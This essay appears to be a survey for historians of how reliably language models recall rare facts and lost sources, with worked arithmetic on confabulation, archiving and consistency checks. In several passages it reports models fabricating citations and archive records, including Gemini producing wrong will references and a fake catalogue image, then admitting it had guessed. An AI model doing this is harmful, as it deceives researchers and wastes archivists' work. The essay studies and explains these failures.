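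When GPT-4.1 tried to reproduce *A Game of Thrones*, its near-verbatim recall was 0%, but it wrote a fluent scene with the right characters in the right snowy forest. Its version has "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". The novel also has a pale shape in the trees at that point, but describes it in different words. Ahmed and colleagues established that the scene was an imitation by searching the novel for phrases from GPT-4.1's version. If the novel had been lost, a reader could easily have taken the imitation for the original.

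## How accurate is recall of rarely mentioned material?

A historian often doesn't need the exact wording of a lost source and may need only a fact from it, such as when a mill closed or who wrote an article. Researchers can measure how often models get such facts right by asking about sources that survive. Accuracy falls as the material gets rarer.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of training documents that mentioned the question's subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) found that models were reliable from memory only on popular subjects and needed to retrieve documents for the rest.

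### A formula for size and rarity

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined rarity and model size in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and the models produced 8,913 references. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

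An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and scored it field by field. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A field scored 1 if it matched the real publication, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if SourceVerify could not tell, with partial credit for abbreviated or incomplete matches. Missing fields did not count. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier would therefore score

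(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

The researchers set negative totals to zero, then multiplied the score by 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how relevant the reference was, so a real paper on the wrong subject scored zero. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors handled the comparison with human reviewers. In 301 human ratings, SourceVerify never marked a fake reference as real, though it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

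The formula for the resulting quality score is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted it to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They got α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. The paper does not state the unit for P, but these values make sense only if it is billions.

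For a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the formula gives

1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 = 0.34, and σ(0.34) = 0.58

For rural dropout prevention, the same model gets

1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19 = −1.77, and σ(−1.77) = 0.15

Larger models do better on both. Based on the fitted values, making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as having about 1,650 times as many works on the topic.

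Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a theory about how models store facts. According to the theory, a network has more facts to store than independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Retrieving one fact picks up some interference from the others, and with N directions the typical interference is about 1/√N. The model can recall a fact if its signal, s, is stronger than that, meaning s√N is greater than 1. Frequent mention increases s, and a larger model has a larger N. The logarithm of s√N is log s + ½ log N, which is why the formula adds a term for the topic to a term for the model. This argument doesn't prove the formula, and their data don't rule out other explanations.

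The formula accounts for 60% of the variance in scores across the 16 models. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works on the topic adds another 18%. Much of the rest seems to come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters, but Llama scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 only 0.05.

Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. But even a paper with 806 citations is far better known than most newspaper articles. The smallest models often had little to recall. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication.

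The best model in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These scores probably overstate how well a model would do on a lost source. The models could list any references, and Smith and colleagues note that such lists are likely to over-represent well-known works. A historian has to ask about one particular article, whether or not the model can recall it. A topic with 32 scholarly works is also better documented than many small-town newspapers. The formula gives a score of 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter model on a topic with a single work, but that extrapolates beyond the data,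 and the formula may hold only for scholarly references in English.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures. They tested 13 models, without search access, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

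Each test of whether a model had stored a fact used the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. Given this passage, the model completed the sentence in one task and answered a question about it in the other. It did each task eight times, and the fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. The answers were meant to be impossible to guess from the passage.

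In a stricter test of recall, the model got no passage and had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions asked for the fact in the order Wikipedia presented it, and two asked for it in reverse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the most capable models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, even though the models had stored nearly as many of them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the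 popular ones, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. It could therefore recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones.

Many models can reason before they answer. Doing so recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts. It recovered no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model retrieve facts it has already stored. If a model has retained nothing from a lost newspaper, longer reasoning is unlikely to produce the right answer and may produce a wrong answer with better arguments behind it.

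Models were no less accurate on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were multiple-choice. A historian who has narrowed the mill's closure to four possible years could therefore list them for the model, which might pick out a date that it couldn't produce unprompted. But guessing alone would give the right answer a quarter of the time.

The 95–98% figure comes from Wikipedia, an unusually favourable source, so it does not show that models store nearly everything they have trained on. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and other websites copy and paraphrase it. Even its least-visited pages cover subjects that someone considered worth an encyclopedia article. A lost newspaper article may have had none of these advantages. The storage test also requires the text around the fact, which a historian would rarely have.

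### The singleton rate

A model that remembered everything in its training data would still make some errors, because people also ask about facts that were never in that data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on such errors that depends on the singleton rate, roughly the share of training examples that contain a fact found nowhere else in the data.

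For simplicity, their theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possibilities and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing one person's birthday does not help you work out anyone else's. The theorem also assumes that the training data consist of N questions, each paired with either the correct answer or "I don't know", and that there is only one way to write each answer. Finally, it assumes that people later ask the model questions with the same frequencies as in the training data.

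The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. The theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. To calculate it, you take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, and compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the distribution the training data came from. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

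Suppose the data contain a billion statements about birthdays, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. The limit is then

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ = 0.19 − δ

so a well-calibrated model would give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time. The theorem needs a lot of data to be informative. With only 10,000 statements, the term that contains N is about 0.9, and the limit falls below zero.

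The theorem shows that some errors are unavoidable on facts that never appeared in training. It does not imply that a model gets facts wrong if they appeared only once. It builds on a method from Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays you come across are ones you see only once, then about 20% of the birthdays you come across next will probably be new to you. A model could remember every birthday it saw once and still make errors on the ones it never saw.

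The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model will fail on a lost article that appeared only once in its training data. The experiments on how well models retain single copies are better evidence on that question. The theorem is more relevant to a historian who asks many questions about an obscure town. If the training data mention most facts about the town only once, they probably omit many others, and the model will have to guess at those or decline to answer.

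The theorem's assumptions also differ from real cases in ways that could lower or raise the error rate. A newspaper's contents are not random, so a model might correctly infer that a mill closed during the Depression without having seen any report of it. But real training data contain mistakes, which would tend to raise the error rate above the theorem's limit.

### What changes when a model can decline to answer

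A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated and its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They blame its persistence partly on how developers test their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for correct answers. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

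They propose telling the model that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Instructions alone may not be enough, however. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

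Declining to answer some questions can make a model's remaining answers much more trustworthy, though it doesn't give the historian any more correct ones. Take the invented model from earlier, which recalls 10% of its answers, with 90% accuracy, and confabulates the rest, with 5% accuracy. Only 13.5% of its answers are right. If it declined nine out of ten of the questions on which it would have confabulated, about 50% of its remaining answers would be right.

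### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models decline to answer. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and the humanities, which models answer without tools. The firm's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it is the share that got a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

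The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The settings refer to how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
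| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the most accurate recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives its accuracy as 79% and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of those it did not get right, and declined to answer the rest. Models' recall has improved greatly since the benchmark's launch, when the highest net score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have since become harder.

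Recalling many facts and declining to answer when recall fails appear to be separate abilities. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. More reasoning does not guarantee a lower rate either, since Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at its medium setting and 11% at its high one.

A high hallucination rate does little damage when a model knows most of the answers. Fable gave a wrong answer to only about 12% of all the questions. But the rate matters a great deal for obscure material. Suppose two models each know the answers to 10% of a historian's questions about a lost newspaper, and guess at the rest as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon do on the benchmark:

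0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.59) = 16%

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 74%

The first figure is the share of answers that would be right for the model that guesses as often as Astra, and the second is the same share for the model that guesses as often as Argon. Both models know equally little about the newspaper. The calculation assumes they would guess as often about an obscure newspaper as they do on the benchmark, which nobody appears to have tested.

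If a model declines to answer, the newspaper may still have printed the report. The model may not have been trained on the article, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it, as Gemini 3 Pro did with more than a third of the rare Wikipedia facts it had stored.

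## Did the source the model names ever exist?

When a historian can't find an article, it may be lost or a model may have invented it. In either case, the link is dead, the catalogue has no entry and no library has a copy. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, explains in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that before ChatGPT a citation almost certainly referred to something real, even if it was hard to get. Now she often can't find the source and can't prove that it is fake either. A librarian can say at most that a real article should have turned up in a certain place and did not.

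How much that absence means depends on how many real articles would be missing from the same place.

### Dead links without a snapshot

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links that ten AI systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as dead if the server didn't respond or returned any error other than the one that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. They classed links with a snapshot from any date as stale, meaning that the link had once worked, and the rest as hallucinated.

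By this rule, each of the ten systems hallucinated between 3% and 13% of its links. The table shows five of them. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write a long report.

| System | Dead links | Stale (snapshot exists) | "Hallucinated" (no snapshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
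| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

These are older systems, and newer ones may do better. All ten could search the web, so the figures do not measure how accurately models recall sources from training alone, which is probably much worse. Rao and colleagues cite a study of medical questions in which models without web access gave valid links only 40–70% of the time.

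A page is truly lost if it once existed and nobody archived it, and the rule classes all such pages as hallucinated.

### What a missing snapshot is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 dead links, of which 60 once led to real pages and 40 are inventions. Suppose also that the Wayback Machine saved 70% of the real pages. It then has snapshots for 42 of the real links and lacks them for the other 18. It also lacks them for all 40 invented links, so 58 links have no snapshot, and the chance that one of these was real is

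18 / (18 + 40) = 31%

Under the rule that Rao and colleagues used, all 58 would count as hallucinated, though only 40 were.

The same calculation works with odds. The probability of a missing snapshot is 1 if the link is invented and 1 − c if the page was real, where c is the share of real pages that the archive saved. The likelihood ratio is 1 − c, or 0.3 here, so a missing snapshot reduces the odds that the page was real from 60:40 to 18:40.

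The value of c makes a large difference:

| Share of real pages archived | Real links without a snapshot | Chance that a link without a snapshot was real |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 39 | 49% |
| 62% | 23 | 36% |
| 70% | 18 | 31% |
| 90% | 6 | 13% |
| 98% | 1 | 3% |

All of these values except 70% come from measurements. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) took four samples of 1,000 web addresses in late 2010 and searched for copies in public archives and search engines' caches. They found copies of 98% of the pages that people had bookmarked on the site Delicious and 91% of those in a large web directory, but only 35% of the pages behind randomly chosen short links. The 62% comes from the Internet Archive's check of Pew's sample, which found saved copies of about 16 in every 26 dead addresses.

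An average value of c for the whole web can be badly wrong for a particular newspaper. According to Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, the archive collected 1.2 million snapshots of 100 major news homepages between January and mid-May 2025, but only 148,628 in the next four and a half months. Deck and Tameez found that many local papers now also block the archive's crawlers. A missing snapshot is therefore weaker evidence against a local news story from 2026 than against a popular page from 2010. The historian can estimate c better by checking how many other articles from the same site and month the archive has.

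The chance that a dead link without a snapshot was once real also depends on how often the model invents links. If only ten of the 100 dead links had been real, three of those ten would lack a snapshot, as would all 90 invented ones, and the chance would fall from 31% to 3%.

This arithmetic can also correct the rates in the first table. If the archive saved 70% of real pages, there should be about 30 real links without a snapshot for every 70 stale ones. Stale links made up 6.6% of OpenAI Deep Research's total, so another 2.8% were probably real pages that nobody archived. That would lower its rate of invented links from 3.5% to 0.7%. The same correction lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research's rate only from 13.3% to about 11%. An unarchived link was therefore probably real if it came from OpenAI's system, but probably invented if it came from Google's. The 70% is an assumption, but the two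 systems would differ greatly at any plausible value.

Rao and colleagues concede that real pages that were never archived push their rates up, but they still call the rates conservative lower bounds. One reason they give is that they left out links to sites that blocked their automated visits, and some of those links might be dead. But when they opened 383 such links from a second dataset in a real browser, only 0.3% were dead. Leaving them out therefore can't have lowered the rates by much, and the unarchived pages could easily have raised them by more.

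The correction doesn't change the results for GPT-4o Search Preview or three other OpenAI models, because they had no stale links. Together they gave about 109 dead links. If ten of those had been real pages, and the archive had saved 70% of such pages, the chance of it missing all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. So almost all of the 109 were probably invented, unless the archive lookups failed for these models, which would also have produced zero stale links.

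Rao and colleagues also released a tool, urlhealth, that lets a model check its links and replace the bad ones before it answers. This greatly reduced the number of dead links, which is what most readers want, but a historian might prefer to see the dead links, since a stale one can lead to a snapshot of a page that has vanished. The tool looks for a snapshot only when a server reports that a page is missing. If a newspaper closed and its whole domain lapsed, no server would respond, and the tool would label the link "unknown".

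### An audit that mistook real works for phantoms

A careless search can make a real, easily found source look invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew that figure and published a new audit of the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

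Most of the difference came from how the first audit read the references. Extracting the text from PDF files often removed the space between a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) and the words after it. The program then looked up an identifier with extra letters on the end, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. It also counted fragments of tables and captions as references, and it found no references at all in 16 of the 50 papers, which İlter had not noticed. İlter also corrected the study period from 16 months to four and a half, and withdrew a claim, based on the longer period, that the rate was stable over time.

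The new audit took references from the papers' source files rather than their PDFs. It also separated references that a completed search did not find from those whose search failed, so an offline database could not make a reference look fake. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand, with help from Claude.

The first audit labeled 939 references as phantoms. None of them was a fabrication, and the new program automatically confirmed 652 as real works. The first audit also missed all 13 references that were fabricated, nine of which were in papers where it had found no references.

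Even the better program was poor at identifying fabricated references. It listed 49 references as not found or as having an identifier that belonged to a different work, but only five of them were fabricated. Many of the others were real works that the databases didn't list, or reports and blog posts that the program had misclassified as scholarly papers. When fabrications are this rare, most references that a search fails to find will be real. A failed search is much more worrying for a reference straight from a chatbot, because no author has checked it or had a reason to choose it.

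Ready-made checking tools have similar problems. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Hallucinator caught 29 and wrongly flagged 28. From these figures, the likelihood ratio for a flag from Hallucinator is

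(29/33) / (28/71) = 2.2

This ratio was the highest of the five, and it means a flag only about doubles the odds that a reference is bad. HalRef flagged 75% of the good references and 73% of the bad ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a historian should treat a flag as a reason to search by hand, not as proof that the reference is bad.

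### References made from real parts

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited a paper on "ContrastiveMix" by Lin, Chen and Liu. A paper on ContrastiveMix did appear at the conference the reference named, but Do, Lee and Hwang wrote it, and it was about a different problem.

Such references can pass a check of their identifiers. Two of the nine gave the correct identifier from the preprint server arXiv for the paper they distorted. One of these cited *Self-Refine*, a well-known paper from 2023, with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only whether the identifier exists would accept it. Comparing titles is not enough either, because a small change can look like a typing error and a large one can stop the search from finding the real work. İlter's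 program also compared authors, but this identified only two of the nine chimeric references. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

The same pattern appears in other fields. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) screened 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They searched by hand for 464 suspicious ones and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. Thirteen seemed to be completely invented, and the other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. One had the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 paper, but listed three prominent researchers who had not written it. All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that language models caused the errors, though the references alone can't prove it. İlter notes that a faulty reference manager or an author writing from memory could produce some of the same errors.

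If a model names the wrong author for a source, the error can be much harder to detect when the source is lost, because no one can open it to check. A model might attribute a real lost pamphlet to someone who wrote about the same subject, and a catalogue entry that gave only the title would seem to confirm the whole reference.

Chimeric references also give a historian a reason to keep looking when a search fails, because the reference may be a garbled version of a real source. In İlter's audit, five of the nine chimeric references had titles so altered that the program's searches didn't find the real works. Searching separately for the subject, the supposed author and any unusual name in the title might have found them.

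### Requests for records that never existed

Archives have begun to receive requests for sources that never existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs one of the most widely used archives on humanitarian history, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even entire platforms. Vergano names two of these inventions in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

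Some current models often decline to answer, so the notice also goes too far in claiming that generative AI tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. The notice is more useful in explaining why a search might fail. The model may have invented the reference, the reference may be incomplete, or another institution may hold the document. The ICRC adds that a failed search does not mean it is withholding anything, presumably because some people had concluded that it was.

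The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Sarah Falls, who oversees its work with researchers, told Vergano that some of these cite invented primary sources, and that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book should be listed in many catalogues, but a letter may be listed only in one archive's inventory, or in none if nobody has described the box it is in. The library plans to ask researchers whether a reference came from AI, and to limit the time staff spend checking.

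A model can give an archival reference number that exists but belongs to a different document. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how Lyn James, a family historian, asked Gemini for the 1652 will of Francis Beaton. Gemini gave four reference numbers in a series at the UK's National Archives that does hold wills from the right court. All four numbers existed, but they were for other men's wills. Gemini then produced a picture of a catalogue entry for the will, with "Archives" misspelled. It later said it had guessed the numbers, though a model's account of its own references isn't reliable evidence either. The magazine ran its own test and got five more references, none of which belonged to anyone called Beaton.

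Francis Beaton was probably real, since another man's will mentions a son of that name. He may have left a will that has not survived, but Gemini's answer is not evidence that he did, because Gemini could have produced the same answer from a real name and a real series.

### Where to search first

A historian should usually check whether the publication existed before looking for the article. Suppose a model claims that a small-town weekly reported a mill's closure in March 1931. If a press directory from that year listed 95% of such newspapers, only 5% of real weeklies would be missing from it, so not finding this one (a likelihood ratio of 0.05, real to invented) would be strong evidence that the model invented it. An index of newspaper articles might cover only 2% of what small weeklies printed. A real article would then be missing 98% of the time, so not finding it (a ratio of 0.98) would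 be practically no evidence.

Finding that the newspaper existed doesn't confirm that the article did, because models often attribute invented articles to real publications. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT's fabricated citations always named real journals. But a catalogue may still expose a mistake. If the newspaper was a weekly that came out on Fridays, an issue dated on a Tuesday is unlikely, and if it closed in 1929, it could not have reported anything in 1931. Denny and colleagues caught one false reference partly because no paper in the volume began on the cited page.

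Reviews, bibliographies and later citations come next, since they may show that someone once had the source in hand. A citation printed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is good evidence that a source existed, but a more recent one may have come from a model too. Even ten recent papers that cite the same lost report might all have copied one invented reference. Badalova and Mayr report an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Invented references have also reached Google Scholar, according to Information Today, which recommends searching for the exact title but warns that this isn't foolproof.

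If the reference has an identifier, the historian should look it up and compare the title, authors and date with the official record. An identifier that leads to a different work is evidence against the reference, but it doesn't prove that the source never existed. İlter found 30 real works cited with another work's identifier.

For a web page, the search should continue after the address fails. Klein and Nelson (2010), in *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure*, recommend looking for archived copies first, then searching for the page's title, then for its most distinctive words, and finally working out what it was about from the pages that link to it. They tested the title and word searches on 309 live pages that they treated as missing. Searching for the title, and then for the distinctive words if that failed, returned more than 75% of the pages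 as the top result. But they took the words from a copy of the page, which a historian would not have if the page were really lost.

Klein and Nelson argue that most missing pages have only moved. They cite a study from 2000 in which 23–53% of the links in computer science papers no longer worked, but after a more thorough search, only 3% of the linked pages could not be found. The web has changed a lot since then, but a page that has moved is still easy to mistake for one that is lost or invented.

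A historian can also try other collections, such as Common Crawl and national web archives. Checking several helps, since *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* estimated the coverage of a single crawl of German university sites at only 46%. Even if no crawl saved the article, one may have saved the newspaper's front page from that day, with the headline on it.

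The likelihood ratios of several failed searches can be multiplied only if the searches miss real pages independently. If two archives each saved 70% of real pages and missed the rest independently, both would miss only 9%, and the chance that the link in the earlier example was real would fall from 31% to 12%. But archives tend to miss the same obscure pages. If the second archive had none of the pages that the first one missed, searching it would add no evidence, and the chance would still be 31%.

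## Do consistency and confidence show that a model is remembering?

If every search for a source fails, a historian can still test the model that named it. The usual tests assume that a model asked the same question repeatedly will give similar answers if it is recalling a fact and different answers if it is making one up. They are attractive here because they need no documents.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

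A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. At zero they hardly change, while at 1 the software samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a check that uses this variation and needs neither a database nor access to the model's internals. In the version that *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes, a researcher gets one answer at temperature zero and several more at a high temperature, then scores how well the wording of the first matches the others.

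Wording is a poor guide to meaning, since "March 1931" and "The mill closed in March 1931" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how much the meaning varies. They asked a model the same question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then compared the answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other, given the question. The semantic entropy depends on the share of answers, p, in each group:

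semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers "March 1931" seven times, "May 1931" twice and "June 1932" once. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in units called nats. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. This is the discrete version, which needs only the answers. The full version also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer, and the two work about equally well.

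Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. A version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69.

A program that checks consistency by grouping answers can make mistakes when dates vary in detail. Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998 when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The program put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A historian could avoid this by asking for the month and year every time.

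A longer answer has to be split into separate claims before its consistency can be tested, because a model may mention different facts each time it writes a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little online coverage, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A historian could use the same approach to test a newspaper's name, an article's date and its author separately.

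### Asking for the authors separately

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied the idea to citations. They asked six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if Bing found no match. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B.

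They then tried two ways of detecting invented papers without a search engine. With direct queries, they asked the model ten times whether a paper existed. With indirect queries, they asked it in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then had it compare the lists of names. The indirect method is based on how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. For GPT-4, it scored an AUROC of 0.878, about the same as the best direct query, at 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect method did better than the direct ones.

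The indirect method failed when a title suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

The opposite failure, in which a model cannot say who wrote a real paper, now looks more serious for obscure sources. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote 9,108 real papers. They measured the error rate as the share of distinct names, across the real and generated author lists, that appear on only one list. If a paper has four authors and a model gives two of them plus two wrong names, the two omitted names and the two wrong ones are errors, so the rate is four out of six, or 67%.

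All three models had error rates above 98% for papers with no more than two citations, which made up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample. The rate fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude on the most cited papers. A model that gets nearly every name wrong can pass the author test only by repeating the same wrong names, so the test would probably reject many real papers. However, the prompt did not let the models decline to answer, and newer models may do better.

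A model that answers inconsistently may still have retained something. Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing, which would normally mean that about 84% of its choices were right. They conclude that the main problem is retrieval, as Calderon and colleagues did for facts from Wikipedia.

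I think this overstates how much the model had stored. Zhong and colleagues found that the titles of little-cited papers hardly appear in two public training collections, though their counts were sensitive to formatting. GPT-4o may have picked some lists because it associated the names with the subject. In a harder version, each wrong list differed from the right one by a single name, and GPT-4o did about as well as before. But if a different name was changed in each wrong list, it could have found the right one by picking the list most like the others. When the wrong lists instead included a real collaborator of the first author, its score fell but stayed far above chance.

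If a historian lists possible authors of a lost pamphlet, the model will probably pick one even if the real author isn't among them.

### How confident is the model?

A researcher can also measure a model's confidence in an answer. The simplest way is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A third, called P(True), is to show the model a proposed answer alongside others it has generated and measure the probability it gives to the option "True".

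These numbers are hard to interpret unless the model is calibrated, so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement between repeated answers is calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and their questions included SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

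Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Small ones did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training. If a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them are right, lowering those probabilities would make it better at predicting text, so training should lower them. This works only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

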